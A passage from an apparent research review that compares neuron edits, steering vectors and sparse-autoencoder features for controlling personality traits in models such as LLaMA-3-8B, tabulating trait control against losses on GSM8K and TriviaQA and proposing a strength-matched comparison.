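Neurons may still separate personality from knowledge well enough if researchers choose them well. In the study of safety neurons, a small share of a model's neurons was enough to transfer most of the effect of safety training. A layer of LLaMA-3-8B also has 14,336 output vectors for a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, so a large enough group of neurons could produce almost any direction. DPN-LE can't do this, because it fixes the proportions of its changes in advance. If researchers could set each amount freely, they could use 72 neurons to avoid up to 71 chosen knowledge directions and still have one direction left to change. That direction might have little effect on the trait, though, and a steering vector would give them thousands more to choose from.

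The table compares the methods on the evidence available.

| Unit and method | Trait control | Measured cost | Models | Trait strength matched? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons: NPTI | 9.43 out of 10 | GSM8K −1.8 or −28.4 points, depending on the study | LLaMA-3-8B | No |
| Neurons: DPN-LE, γ = 0.8 | 8.02 out of 10 | GSM8K −7.7, TriviaQA −7.2 | LLaMA-3-8B | No |
| Direction: regression | Works on forced choices, weak in open text | Gibberish above strength 0.4 | Llama 3.3 70B | No |
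| Direction: mean difference | Average shift of 31 points | Valid answers fell from 96% to 78% | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | No |
| Direction: Assistant Axis with capping | Keeps the default character, adds no trait | None, according to Lu and colleagues | Qwen 3 32B, Llama 3.3 70B | Not applicable |
| Features: one per trait | Average shift of 17 points | Valid answers unchanged at 96% | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | No |
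| Features: weighted sets | Clear for conscientiousness, poor for openness | Incoherent text at high strengths | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | No |

Editing single features has small side effects, but it also produces only about half the average shift of the mean-difference vector, so part of the advantage may be that these edits are weaker. The neuron methods look worse partly because their developers and rivals tested them on arithmetic, where losses are easy to detect. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B would be a convenient model for a fair comparison, since SAEs already exist for all its layers. Researchers could tune a neuron edit, a mean-difference vector and a set of features until a judge gave the edited models' open-ended answers the same trait score, then test all three on GSM8K and TriviaQA. Testing a projected version of each edit as well would show whether protecting knowledge matters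 more than the choice of unit.
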